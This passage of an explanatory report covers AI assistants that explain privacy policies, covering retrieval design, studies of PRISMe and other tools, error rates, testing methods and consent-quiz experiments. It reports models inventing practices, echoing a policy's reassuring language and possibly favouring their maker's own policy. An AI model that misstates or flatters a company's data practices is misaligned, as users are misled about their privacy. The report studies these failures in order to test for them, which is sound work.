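1. The tool downloads the policy and removes menus and other clutter.
2. It splits the text into passages, ideally where the subject changes.
3. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
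4. The tool turns the user's question into numbers in the same way and picks the passages that match it best.
5. A language model receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.
6. The tool shows the answer with links to the passages, or declines to answer if no passage was similar enough.

The score in step 4 is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

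similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The question "Can staff read my chats?" can therefore match a passage about "authorised personnel" who "access content", even though they share no words.

The assistant first needs to collect the same set of documents that an auditor would. If it downloaded only OpenAI's privacy policy, it would miss the opt-out's exception for rated replies. It could then tell the depot worker that the opt-out has no exceptions, and link to a real paragraph that lists none.

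Other tools score the whole policy against a set of criteria. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) describes PRISMe, a browser extension that combines such a score with a chat. When someone visits a website, PRISMe sends the entire policy to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to act as a data-protection expert on an ethics council, choose criteria that suit the site and rate the policy from 1 to 5 on each. PRISMe averages the ratings and displays a red face for an average below 2.5, a yellow face from 2.5 to 3 and a green face above 3. Users can click through to a list of problems, a dashboard of ratings and the chat.

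PRISMe averages a policy's ratings, which can hide a serious problem. A policy rated 4, 4, 4 and 1 averages 3.25 and gets a green face. Some people who tried PRISMe were confused to see a green face above a warning. The model also applies different criteria to different sites, which makes scores hard to compare. The researchers set the colour thresholds by hand, using 20 sites that volunteers had already rated, and acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for what a policy's score should be. An answer shown with its source passage is easier to check than a score, because a reader can compare the two.

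### What PRISMe's users felt they understood

Freiberger and colleagues tested PRISMe with 22 people aged 18 to 64 in two German cities. The participants ranged from novices to a data protection officer, and all said they rarely or never read privacy policies. After a demonstration, they explored the policies of a news site and PayPal, compared four online bookshops that charged the same price, and then visited any sites they liked. This took about half an hour on average.

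PRISMe let participants choose short, medium or long answers at a beginner, basic or expert level. It also suggested three questions after each answer, and novices relied heavily on these.

Every participant said the simpler language helped them understand. PRISMe scored 88.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where a typical score is about 70. Many participants also said they had become more aware of privacy. But some couldn't tell why a policy had received its rating, and one doubted whether the information came from the policy at all.

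These results measure how well people felt they understood. The researchers acknowledge that they asked no questions with known right answers and had no comparison group. A fluent but wrong answer could have produced the same satisfaction.

The researchers checked the chat's answers in an earlier report on the same participants, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), and found problems in 60 of 368 (16.3%). Seventeen of these came from technical limits, mainly policies that PRISMe had only partly downloaded. The other 43 came from the model, which omitted relevant information 12 times, repeated a policy's soothing language 12 times, gave a generic answer 8 times, invented something 5 times, misunderstood the question 4 times and contradicted itself twice. The researchers did not count it as invention when the model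 filled a gap in the policy with correct general knowledge without telling the user.

PRISMe's chat first worked from the whole policy. The researchers then added retrieval of at most four passages, each with a similarity of at least 0.5, and reran 339 of the questions.

| What the new version did | Questions |
|---|---|
| Gave a correct answer, faithful to the policy | 185 |
| Gave a faulty answer | 11 |
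| Declined because the policy didn't cover the subject | 45 |
| Declined because the policy was too vague | 42 |
| Declined because it had only part of the policy | 13 |
| Declined because it missed the passage, or the question needed the whole policy | 43 |

PRISMe gave 196 answers, of which 94% were correct and 40 were noticeably more precise than before, but it declined to answer 42% of the questions. It said it couldn't answer one about security measures, although the policy listed "firewalls, data encryption, and access controls". The 11 faulty answers and the 56 refusals caused by the tool's own limits add up to 67 failures in 339 questions. That is no better than the earlier 60 in 368, but users can now see most of the failures.

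Freiberger and colleagues conclude that retrieval eliminated hallucinations (invented content). None of the 196 answers contained any, and the tool avoided all five of the original cases. But the true hallucination rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, approximately 3 ÷ 196), which is about the same as the original rate of 5 in 368.

### Spoken and written answers in virtual reality

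*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues, 2026) compared a text chat assistant with a talking human figure. Twenty-one people wore a headset, browsed a simulated app store and chose one of three productivity apps or none. They did this first without help, then with each assistant, in varying order. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o and came with ten traffic-light ratings.

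Some participants found the figure natural and engaging, while one "hated having someone stare at [them]". Others disliked its fixed pace or wanted to see its answers in writing. The text chat let participants reread and check an answer, though some felt overwhelmed by the amount of text. People chose apps for their price, usefulness or looks and rarely for their privacy ratings, which they used to rule out apps that scored badly.

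The study can't show which medium explains better. The researchers measured only how well people felt they understood, and they limited the figure's answers to 25 words but not the chat's, which alone could make the spoken answers less complete. For example, in the 48-word answer about ChatGPT's opt-out, written earlier from the audit, the exception for rated replies doesn't appear until word 25. Comparisons with the first round are also weak, because everyone began without help and saw different apps in each round.

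Both tools sent people's questions to outside companies. A question like "Will this app share that I take an antidepressant?" reveals the fact the user wants to protect, so the assistant also needs to explain how it uses people's data.

### A study that tested understanding

In *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024) randomly assigned 100 people either to read a privacy policy or to use an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini. The assistant sorted the policy into ten subjects, summarised them, listed ways to opt out and answered questions. Everyone then took a comprehension test of three multiple-choice questions about what data the company collects, who it shares the data with and what rights users have.

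People with the assistant answered 2.6 of the 3 questions correctly on average, compared with 1.8 for those who read the policy. They also took less time, 5.5 minutes rather than 15.8.

This is the best evidence here that an assistant can improve understanding, but it is weak. Three questions can cover only the main points, and the assistant organised its summary around much the same subjects, so someone could get full marks without knowing any exceptions. The paper's statistics also contain errors. The average times and their spread imply an effect about twice as large as the one reported, and the figures for trust don't match either, though those for comprehension do.

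Testing a privacy policy on a language model can't replace testing it on readers. Yuan and colleagues see potential in using models instead of people to evaluate policies, and cite a study by Mori and colleagues in which models answered 85.2% of comprehension questions about privacy policies correctly and people answered 63%. But if models can follow wording that people can't, a company that tested its notice on a model would overestimate how clear the notice is to people.

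### How the answers go wrong

A simplified explanation is faithful if it agrees with both the policy text and the company's actual practice. An explanation can be unfaithful in at least five ways. The first three examples below come from *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025), in which GPT-4o answered questions about the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineers' association.

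| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented practice | The model gave a purpose for collecting location data, although the policy states none |
| Lost condition | Asked whether IEEE would erase data under the GDPR, it began with "Yes" and left out the legal exceptions |
| Legal term misread | It treated editing a profile and unsubscribing from emails as opting out of data collection |
| Silence read as a promise | PRISMe told a user that PayPal undergoes outside audits of its anonymisation, which the policy doesn't specify |
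| Outdated text | An assistant relying on OpenAI's help article from early November 2026 would wrongly have ruled out training on chats that use health records |

Some of these errors depend on the wording of the question. When Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer", the model described the exceptions to erasure. When he asked only for purposes "explicitly stated in the policy", it marked location data as having no stated purpose. Users can't know which phrase they need, so the developer should build such instructions into the tool.

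Outdated text is the easiest of these errors to prevent. PRISMe downloads the policy again on each visit and compares it with the stored copy before reusing an old assessment. Reusing an assessment takes four seconds, most of which is spent on this check, while a new assessment takes 20 seconds.

### Error rates and the models behind them

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) selected them in January 2026 and tested them on the policies of ten popular apps, including ChatGPT. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight combinations of older models and retrieval methods on questions about the GDPR itself.

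| Task | Models and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users' questions about website policies (PRISMe's first chat) | GPT-4o, published 2025 | 16% of answers had a problem |
| Checking whether a policy contains what Article 13 requires (Aryal and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, January 2026 | 91% to 97% of judgements correct |
| Finding contradictions within a policy (Aryal and colleagues) | The same | 9% to 26% of reported contradictions were real |
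| Answering questions about the GDPR (Das and colleagues) | GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, published August 2026 | 20% to 48% of answers had at least one unsupported claim |

The models did well at finding required items but badly at judging whether two statements conflict. None of these studies tested the stronger models released since January 2026. Those models may well have lower error rates, but a company can't assume so without testing the model it uses.

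The figures also measure different things. In the best GPT-5 system that Das and colleagues tested, only 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one. The answers were long, with about 18 claims each. If errors fall independently, the chance of at least one in an answer is

1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^(number of claims) = 1 − 0.985^18 = 24%

which is close to the observed figure. Longer answers therefore carry more risk of a false claim, while shorter ones are more likely to leave out an exception.

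The exact error rates in the GDPR results are doubtful, though the finding that errors are common probably holds. For one GPT-4 system, the paper reports that 18.3% of answers to questions written by a legal expert contradict the evidence, but only 4.2% contain an unsupported claim. The first figure should not exceed the second, because answers that contradict the evidence should also count as containing an unsupported claim.

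A language model can quote a privacy policy accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it, so even when an explanation links to its source, someone has to check whether the passage supports the claim. Aryal and colleagues asked models to quote the sentences behind each contradiction they reported. Between 92% and 98% of the quotations matched the policy closely, and the rest were shortened or merged rather than invented. Yet most of the reported contradictions were wrong. For example, one model reported a contradiction because WhatsApp's policy named an Irish company as the provider in Europe and gave a US company's address for enquiries.

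### Checking an assistant before people use it

The first requirement is an answer key. An audit like the one described earlier supplies most of the answers, but someone with legal and product knowledge should check each one against the documents. The key should include a note wherever the documents are vague or give no answer.

The test should include questions that the documents don't answer, because those tempt a model to guess.

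| Kind of question | Example for ChatGPT | What the key contains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Does deleting a chat delete a memory saved from it? | Not necessarily |
| Fact with an exception | If I turn training off, can OpenAI still train on my chats? | Yes, for example if you rate a reply |
| No answer available | How many chats do staff read? | OpenAI doesn't say |
| False assumption | How do I stop OpenAI giving my chats to advertisers? | OpenAI promises not to share chats with advertisers |
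| Invented feature | How long does ChatGPT keep my Dream Diary? | The documents mention no such feature |

Questions based on false assumptions are especially hard for language models. In the tests by Das and colleagues, 12% to 54% of answers to the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR contained an unsupported claim. One benchmark question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

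*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends testing a model with questions about invented things and counting how often it declines to answer when it has the answer. Instructions that discourage guessing tend to increase needless refusals, and a test that counts only false answers would favour a tool that declines every question.

A tester can also delete the passage that contains an answer and ask the question again. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this with 400 questions from each of three general datasets. The better of its two systems gave a wrong, unsupported answer to 8% of them and declined to answer 83%. To test a privacy assistant, a tester could delete the policy's sentence about staff access and check whether the assistant still answers that nobody reads the chats.

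Each question needs several runs, because a model may answer the same wording differently each time. If an assistant leaves out an exception one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the omission, five runs have a 41% chance and twenty runs have an 88% chance. The wording should also vary between runs. In Aryal and colleagues' study, the models found 18 real contradictions, but only three turned up under more than one combination of model and prompt.

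The tester then splits each answer into separate claims and marks each one as supported, unsupported or contradicted by the source. This won't catch omissions, so the tester also has to check the answer against the key and mark any missing exceptions. Suppose the assistant replies, "Once you turn training off, OpenAI won't train on your chats." This is short and clear, and may match the one paragraph the tool retrieved, but it fails because it leaves out the exception for rated replies.

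These errors shouldn't all count equally. Telling someone that training is off when it is on could lead them to upload a medical letter, while a needless refusal wastes a few minutes of their time. A sensible rule is to block release if any answer contradicts the answer key on training, deletion or human access, and to set a looser limit for other errors. The test has to be repeated whenever the documents, the model or its instructions change.

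### Vague policies and the company's own chatbot

An assistant can't get a definite answer from a policy that doesn't contain one. If a company says it "may share data with trusted partners" without naming them, a faithful summary can't name them either. When a user asked who the trusted partners were, PRISMe's first version guessed, while the version with retrieval declined to answer. Declining was right, but the user still didn't know where the data go.

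Such refusals are still useful to the company. In PRISMe's rerun, 87 of 339 questions concerned something the policy left vague or didn't cover. A company that collected questions like these from a test group would have a list of facts to find out and publish.

A chatbot can't inspect its maker's servers or contracts, so its description of its own data handling comes from its training text, the company's instructions and any documents the product looks up. Users may still trust that description because the chatbot seems to be talking about itself. If the company changed its terms after the model was trained, the chatbot's answers wouldn't reflect the change unless the product supplied the new text. Even PRISMe, which explained other companies' policies, sometimes produced made-up statements about its own ratings.

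The company also has an interest in the answer, because it benefits when users leave training on. It chooses the documents and writes the instructions, and it wouldn't need to tell the chatbot to lie. Saying "we use chats to make your experience better" is enough to steer someone away from turning training off. PRISMe's developers had no stake in the sites they assessed, but their tool still repeated reassuring language from the policies, telling one user that TikTok shares data "with trusted partners to operate and improve the app".

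Aryal and colleagues used an OpenAI model on a set of policies that included ChatGPT's, but they pooled the results, so nobody can tell whether the model treated OpenAI's policy more favourably. A tester could find out by replacing "OpenAI" with an invented company name throughout the documents, asking the same questions and comparing the answers. Running a competitor's model on the same documents would provide a second check.

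For the most important questions, a company can avoid much of the risk by having people write and check the answers in advance. When a user asks about training, deletion or who can read their chats, the chatbot can display a short prewritten answer with its date and a link to the relevant setting. The model only has to identify the question, and can ask the user to confirm it when the wording is unclear.

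## Testing whether people understood, and what understanding changes

An accurate, short and well-timed explanation can still leave people with the wrong idea, often without their noticing. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 US parents whether they understood the privacy terms of a children's learning app, and 85.4% said they did. Only about a third had passed a six-question quiz on those terms, even though the researchers let 113 parents try twice.

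To detect that gap, a company needs to test people's comprehension rather than ask them how well they understood. Willis, Hastak and King (2018) warn in *Customer Confusion Audits*, a report for Australia's financial regulator, that people generally judge their own knowledge badly.

### Choosing the terms and writing the questions

The tester has to pick the facts that matter, because nobody needs to understand every clause of a privacy policy. Willis and colleagues call these "key facts" and define them as facts that can help customers make decisions in their own interest. For a chatbot, key facts are those that could change what someone types or which setting they choose.

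The tester can let users find these facts. Public Citizen's *Joshua Mitts Experiment on Mandatory Disclosure* describes a study in which one group picked out unfavourable terms they wouldn't expect in two kinds of consumer contract. The experimenter then warned a different group about those terms. For chatbots, researchers have already done much of the first stage through surveys and interviews on users' beliefs.

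Asking people about a situation tests their understanding better than asking about wording. Someone can remember the phrase "applies to new chats only" without realising what it means for the message they sent in March. The test below is for ChatGPT, and most of its wrong answers are things real users believe.

| Situation | Right answer | A tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam mentions a medicine while training is on. Months later, Sam turns training off and deletes the chat. What happens to a model that has already trained on it? | It doesn't change | It forgets the chat |
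| Training is off. Sam clicks thumbs-down on a reply. | OpenAI may train on the whole chat | OpenAI can't train on the chat |
| Sam deletes the chat. Could ChatGPT still mention the medicine? | Yes, if it saved the fact as a memory | No, the fact went with the chat |
| Training is off. Who might read the chat? | Some staff and contractors | Nobody, only software |
| Does OpenAI promise not to share Sam's chats with advertisers? | Yes | No |
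| Turn training off in this copy of the settings. | Sam uses the right switch | Sam turns off memory instead |

The written questions need more wrong answer options, such as "the chat trained only Sam's own ChatGPT" or "health-privacy law prevents it". The correct answer to the question about advertisers is reassuring, so people can't get full marks by always choosing the worst outcome. The last item tests whether people can act on what they read.

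An "I don't know" option also separates people who lack a fact from people who believe something false. Stating the fact more prominently can help the first group, but the second may need a sentence that directly corrects the mistake.

In another kind of test, people make a decision with the text in front of them. In slides on the FTC's website, Spurlino describes an experiment in which people accept or reject privacy policies for a chance at a cash prize. The experimenter tells them to care about five "red flags". Accepting a policy with two or fewer flags improves their chance of winning, while accepting one with more earns them nothing. Because the prize gives people a reason to read, the experiment can show how clear a text is to someone who is trying to understand it, but not how many people would try without a prize.

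### Comparison groups, pass marks and sample size

Suppose that, after seeing a new explanation, 60% of people know that staff can read some chats. They may have learned this from the explanation or already known it. To find out, the tester needs to randomly assign people to see the new explanation, the current notice or no notice, like the control group in the fitness-app experiment described earlier.

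The test should also resemble ordinary use. Willis and colleagues point out that questioning people who were asked to read a disclosure gives poor evidence about customers who would never have read it. Participants should come across the explanation in a working copy of the sign-up process, with no instruction to study it. They should be users of the product where possible. The tester should also report how many people gave up partway.

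The tester has to set the pass mark before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to choose one that makes their favoured design win. If the pass mark is five out of six and each question has four options, someone who guesses every answer has about a 0.5% chance of passing, compared with 11% on a true/false quiz. But someone who knows three answers and guesses the other three has about a 16% chance of passing the four-option quiz.

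A total score can also hide the mistake that matters most. A person could get five answers right and still believe that deleting a chat removes what the model learned from it. When a question covers something the user can't undo, a sensible rule is to require a correct answer to that question as well as a passing total.

The number of participants depends on how large an improvement the tester wants to detect. Say that 20% of people pass with the current notice and the company hopes that 40% will pass with the new one. A standard approximation is:

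people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. With these pass rates,

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 = 78.4

so each group needs 79 people. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, each would need 291. Comparing five new designs with the current notice gives chance five opportunities to produce a false winner. Dividing the 5% risk among them replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and raises the requirement to 117 people per group.

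A quiz taken straight after reading mostly measures short-term memory, but the depot worker may need the information weeks later. The tester should ask again after a week or a month, with new situations that test the same facts. If 30% of people are expected not to return, each group must start with 113 people to have 79 at the later quiz. Answering a quiz can itself help people remember, so the tester should give some participants only the later quiz.

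### Six ways of asking parents for consent

Ma and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, though it did not involve chatbots. Parents of children aged 3 to 8 imagined that their child wanted to use KidsZone, a learning app the researchers had adapted from public code. All the parents had to scroll through the same policy of over 1,000 words. They then answered six multiple-choice questions without looking back at it, and decided whether to consent. Five correct answers counted as a pass.

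The researchers randomly assigned parents to six designs. In the table's last three designs, parents who failed the quiz reviewed the material and took the same quiz again. If they failed again, they couldn't consent. The column for passes by the end counts passes on either attempt.

| Design | People | Passed first time | Passed by the end | Median time on policy | Found consent process a burden |
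|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | 17.4% | No retake | 10 s | 17.4% |
| Highlighted text | 47 | 19.1% | No retake | 8 s | 19.1% |
| Highlighted text in six timed pages | 49 | 30.6% | No retake | 55 s | 24.5% |
| Highlighted text with simple notes | 48 | 20.8% | 35.4% | 39 s | 40.8% |
| Highlighted text with simple notes in six timed pages | 55 | 14.5% | 43.6% | 51 s | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then seven timed slides | 48 | 41.7% | 54.2% | 70 s | 31.2% |

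Each slide had a question about one important term, answered with pictures and a few short points. Parents had to stay on each slide for at least five seconds. The slides had the best results, but no design reliably beat plain text after the researchers corrected for comparing all 15 pairs of the six designs. The only reliable difference was between the slides and the timed pages with notes.

The slides may still have had an effect. Taken alone, their lead over plain text would have a p-value of about 0.01, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the designs worked equally well. Ma and colleagues had planned the sample to compare average scores, not pass rates, and groups of 46 to 55 people were too small to settle the question. The slides are promising but need a larger test. Even if the effect is real, parents who got the slides saw the important terms twice, so the repetition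 may have helped more than the pictures or the timer.

Adding more help didn't always improve results. The timed pages with notes had the lowest first-time pass rate, half that of the same timed pages without notes. Chance could explain this, or the notes may have been one more thing to skip.

At 238 words per minute, a person can read about 40 words in 10 seconds. Judging by their reading times, most of the plain-text group scrolled to the end without reading, so their quiz scores are weak evidence of how clear the text was.

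The slides took 70 seconds, but parents who had seen them answered the quiz faster, which offset some of that time. The policy and quiz together took a median of 152 seconds with slides and 122 with plain text. Retaking the quiz added 66 seconds with slides and 143 with the timed pages and notes.

Of the 113 people who retook the quiz, 66.4% improved their score, but only 29 passed. Some of the improvement may not reflect understanding, since the researchers had told people which of their answers were wrong. With four options, ruling out one raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

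The questions had weaknesses. One asked for the age below which US law requires parental consent, but knowing that age doesn't tell parents what the app will do with their child's data. Some wrong answers were easy to dismiss, such as that KidsZone's moderators settle legal disputes by a vote. Even so, only 32.4% knew that disputes go to binding arbitration instead of a court, and a parent could pass without knowing this.

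Of the 1,207 people who started, 914 (76%) didn't finish, and most of them left near the beginning. The final groups were similar in size, which suggests that no single design drove away far more people than the others. But the people who stayed were probably more patient than average, so the burden figures may be too low.

These results may not fully apply to chatbots. The parents made one hypothetical choice about one short policy. Chatbot users make real choices over months, and what they need to know changes when they upload a file or turn on memory. Companies also often train on chats unless the user opts out, so users may never be asked for consent at a point where the slides could be shown.

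### Whether understanding changed the decision

In the three designs without a retake, parents could consent whatever their score. The consent rate was nearly the same for parents who failed the quiz (97.3%) and those who passed (96.9%). A company that recorded only consent clicks would have had no sign that most of these parents had missed important terms.

Of the 32 people in these groups who passed, 31 consented. This sample is too small to conclude that understanding makes no difference, because the true share of informed parents who would refuse could be as high as 16%. KidsZone's policy was also fairly mild. It promised to ask parents before collecting a child's precise location and to delete a child's data on request, so a parent who understood it had little reason to refuse.

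People who passed in the group with highlighting and notes had a lower consent rate, at 70.8%. But 17 people in that group passed, and no whole number out of 17 gives 70.8%, so the figure is unreliable.

A separate experiment suggests that clearer wording may not even change what people think they have agreed to. *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes how Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from privacy policies covering Facebook's use of facial recognition and Google's automated scanning of emails. Some people read vague older versions and others read explicit newer ones. People in both groups thought they had authorised the practices, including ones they considered highly intrusive. They seem to have relied on what they already assumed companies were allowed to do.

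### The case against relying on disclosure

Some legal scholars conclude that explaining data use is the wrong way to protect people. Much of the debate concerns an experiment in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016). They ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, which they presented as supporting the development of medical treatments. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy terms. One version followed all the usual advice, such as clear titles and concrete examples, and another followed none of it. A control group saw a blank screen.

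The terms were alarming because they allowed the survey's operators to sell people's answers and give them to insurance companies. Yet the simpler versions had little or no effect on how well people understood the terms, how much they revealed or what rights they expected. According to the Law School, people were pleased with the policy, and those who had seen the blank screen were satisfied too.

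Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails. To avoid suspicion, the two researchers circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data. Ben-Shahar (2017) later advised the US Congress to look for remedies other than disclosure. He said simplified notices would not change the behaviour of consumers or companies, but the experiment had tested only the claim about consumers.

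There is good evidence that better wording isn't enough, and it can only help people who read it. Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, redesigned the consent process for a US health insurer's chatbot. The simpler language helped people who read it understand how the company might use their data, but few people read it. In the fitness-app experiment, people learned more when the notice had its own screen. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a British review, also lists summary tables and well-timed explanations among promising techniques.

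Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that even a careful reader can't judge the risk. Better notices can't solve this problem. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge one company properly, he would have to question its engineers and read its contracts with suppliers, and thousands of companies hold data about him.

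He also thinks stricter consent requirements can make things worse. When someone clicks "accept" to get rid of a cookie banner, the company gains a record of express consent and may feel entitled to do more with the data. The same could happen with a quiz. If the depot worker passed one and later objected to OpenAI's use of the sertraline chat, the company could cite the score as evidence of understanding.

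Other scholars question whether the decision should rest with the individual at all. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent moves work and liability from companies to individuals. Bougiakiotis (2026), in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, disputes the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it. For example, the depot worker's chat names their manager, and no quiz given to the worker would protect that manager.

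These arguments support rules that work even when nobody reads anything. One is a protective default. A chatbot, for example, could leave training off until the user turns it on. In Malki and colleagues' UK survey, only 7% of users had opted out, so whoever sets the default decides for nearly everyone. Another is data minimisation, or collecting and keeping no more than a service needs. A company that has deleted the sertraline chat can't leak it or train another model on it.

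Solove would also require the company to obtain consent in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks. If people don't reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, a sentence in the privacy notice wouldn't make their consent valid, whether they had opted in or merely failed to opt out.

### What explanations can still do

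People may understand what a company does with their data and accept it. Most people in the UK survey had little or no concern about training on chats, and some may have decided that a useful chatbot was worth it. An explanation hasn't failed just because its readers click "accept". A better measure is whether their choices match what they say they want. For example, a tester could ask people whether they want OpenAI to train on their health questions, then check whether their settings match their answers.

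Solove himself doesn't want to abolish choice. He notes that some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services, and that a law overriding every imperfect decision would leave people little freedom. He compares privacy with medicines and cars, where regulators exclude the worst products and people choose among the rest. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Informed Consent*, also argues for a combined approach rather than relying heavily on consent.

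Notices also serve purposes other than consent. For example, a user who knows that a company promised to delete a chat within 30 days can complain if it doesn't. Susser argues that the usual criticisms undermine consent but not notice, because critics wrongly assume that notice exists only to prepare people for a decision. He also thinks it would be rash to give up notice, despite its flaws, in the hope of stricter laws that may never pass.

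Explanations can also help people decide how much to trust a company. People lost trust after reading the fitness app's notice describing intrusive practices. That reaction is unwelcome to a company with such practices, but useful to one that treats data well and wants people to know it.

Better defaults would still need explaining. If training were off by default, OpenAI would presumably ask people to turn it on, and they would need to know that they couldn't fully undo that choice. They would also need to know about memory, and that staff might read some chats even with training off. Even a legal duty to respect reasonable expectations depends on knowing what people expect, which takes the same surveys and tests as a good explanation.

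The case for protective defaults is strongest where the harm is serious or permanent and few people will see it coming, which seems true of training on health chats. Explanation is easiest to justify where people reasonably want different things, as they seem to with a memory feature that saves their favourite recipes. Protective defaults may also slow a company's improvements to its models, because it would have fewer conversations to train on.

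### Whether users should have to pass a quiz

Demonstrably informed consent would require a company to show that a person both meant to agree and understood the important terms. As Ma and colleagues explain, European law requires proof only that the person agreed.

In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that the stricter standard is practical because companies already use similar checks in online ethics training. The KidsZone experiment, which they co-authored, had less encouraging results. In the three designs that required a pass, 84 of 151 parents (56%) failed both attempts and couldn't consent. Across all six designs, 11.8% of people with at most a high-school education passed on the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. The groups were too small for precise estimates, but a compulsory quiz could shut out the people companies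 already serve worst.

A two-minute quiz would also take 100 million users a total of 3.3 million hours, and most people use more than one product. The requests would affect each other too. PYMNTS's *Contextual Consent* (2026) reports research on a large online platform in which one consent decision influenced later ones. People who had to take a quiz at every sign-up would probably learn to click through it or look up the answers.

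Willis and colleagues describe "confusion audits", in which independent experts test whether a representative sample of a company's actual customers understands key facts. A regulator could then cap the share of customers who are confused about each fact. Similarly, US drug companies must already show that ordinary customers understand the directions before selling certain medicines without a prescription. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), Willis had earlier proposed testing random samples of US financial firms' customers.

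Quizzing a random sample of 400 users would estimate the pass rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the quiz took two minutes, they would spend about 13 hours on it in total. The *COVI White Paper* (2020) describes a similar plan for a health app, whose designers would quiz a random sample of users and revise the app's disclosures based on the results.

An audit also requires the company to explain a term better or change the practice if most customers misunderstand it. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, sets out possible penalties in a review of Willis's work. A court could refuse to enforce the term, or a regulator could investigate the company or treat the misunderstanding as evidence of an unfair practice. A company that writes its own questions could leave out staff access or the exception for rated replies, so someone independent should choose the questions.

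Quizzing every user at ordinary sign-up therefore isn't worth the burden. It may be worth asking one or two questions before a rare choice that is hard to reverse, such as letting a company train on conversations about medical records. The company could ask the depot worker, "If you change your mind later, will models that have already trained on these conversations forget them?" After a wrong answer, the worker would see a short correction and could try again. If the second answer were also wrong, training would stay off and the worker could keep using the chatbot, so the company would lose training data when it explained itself badly, at no loss to the user.
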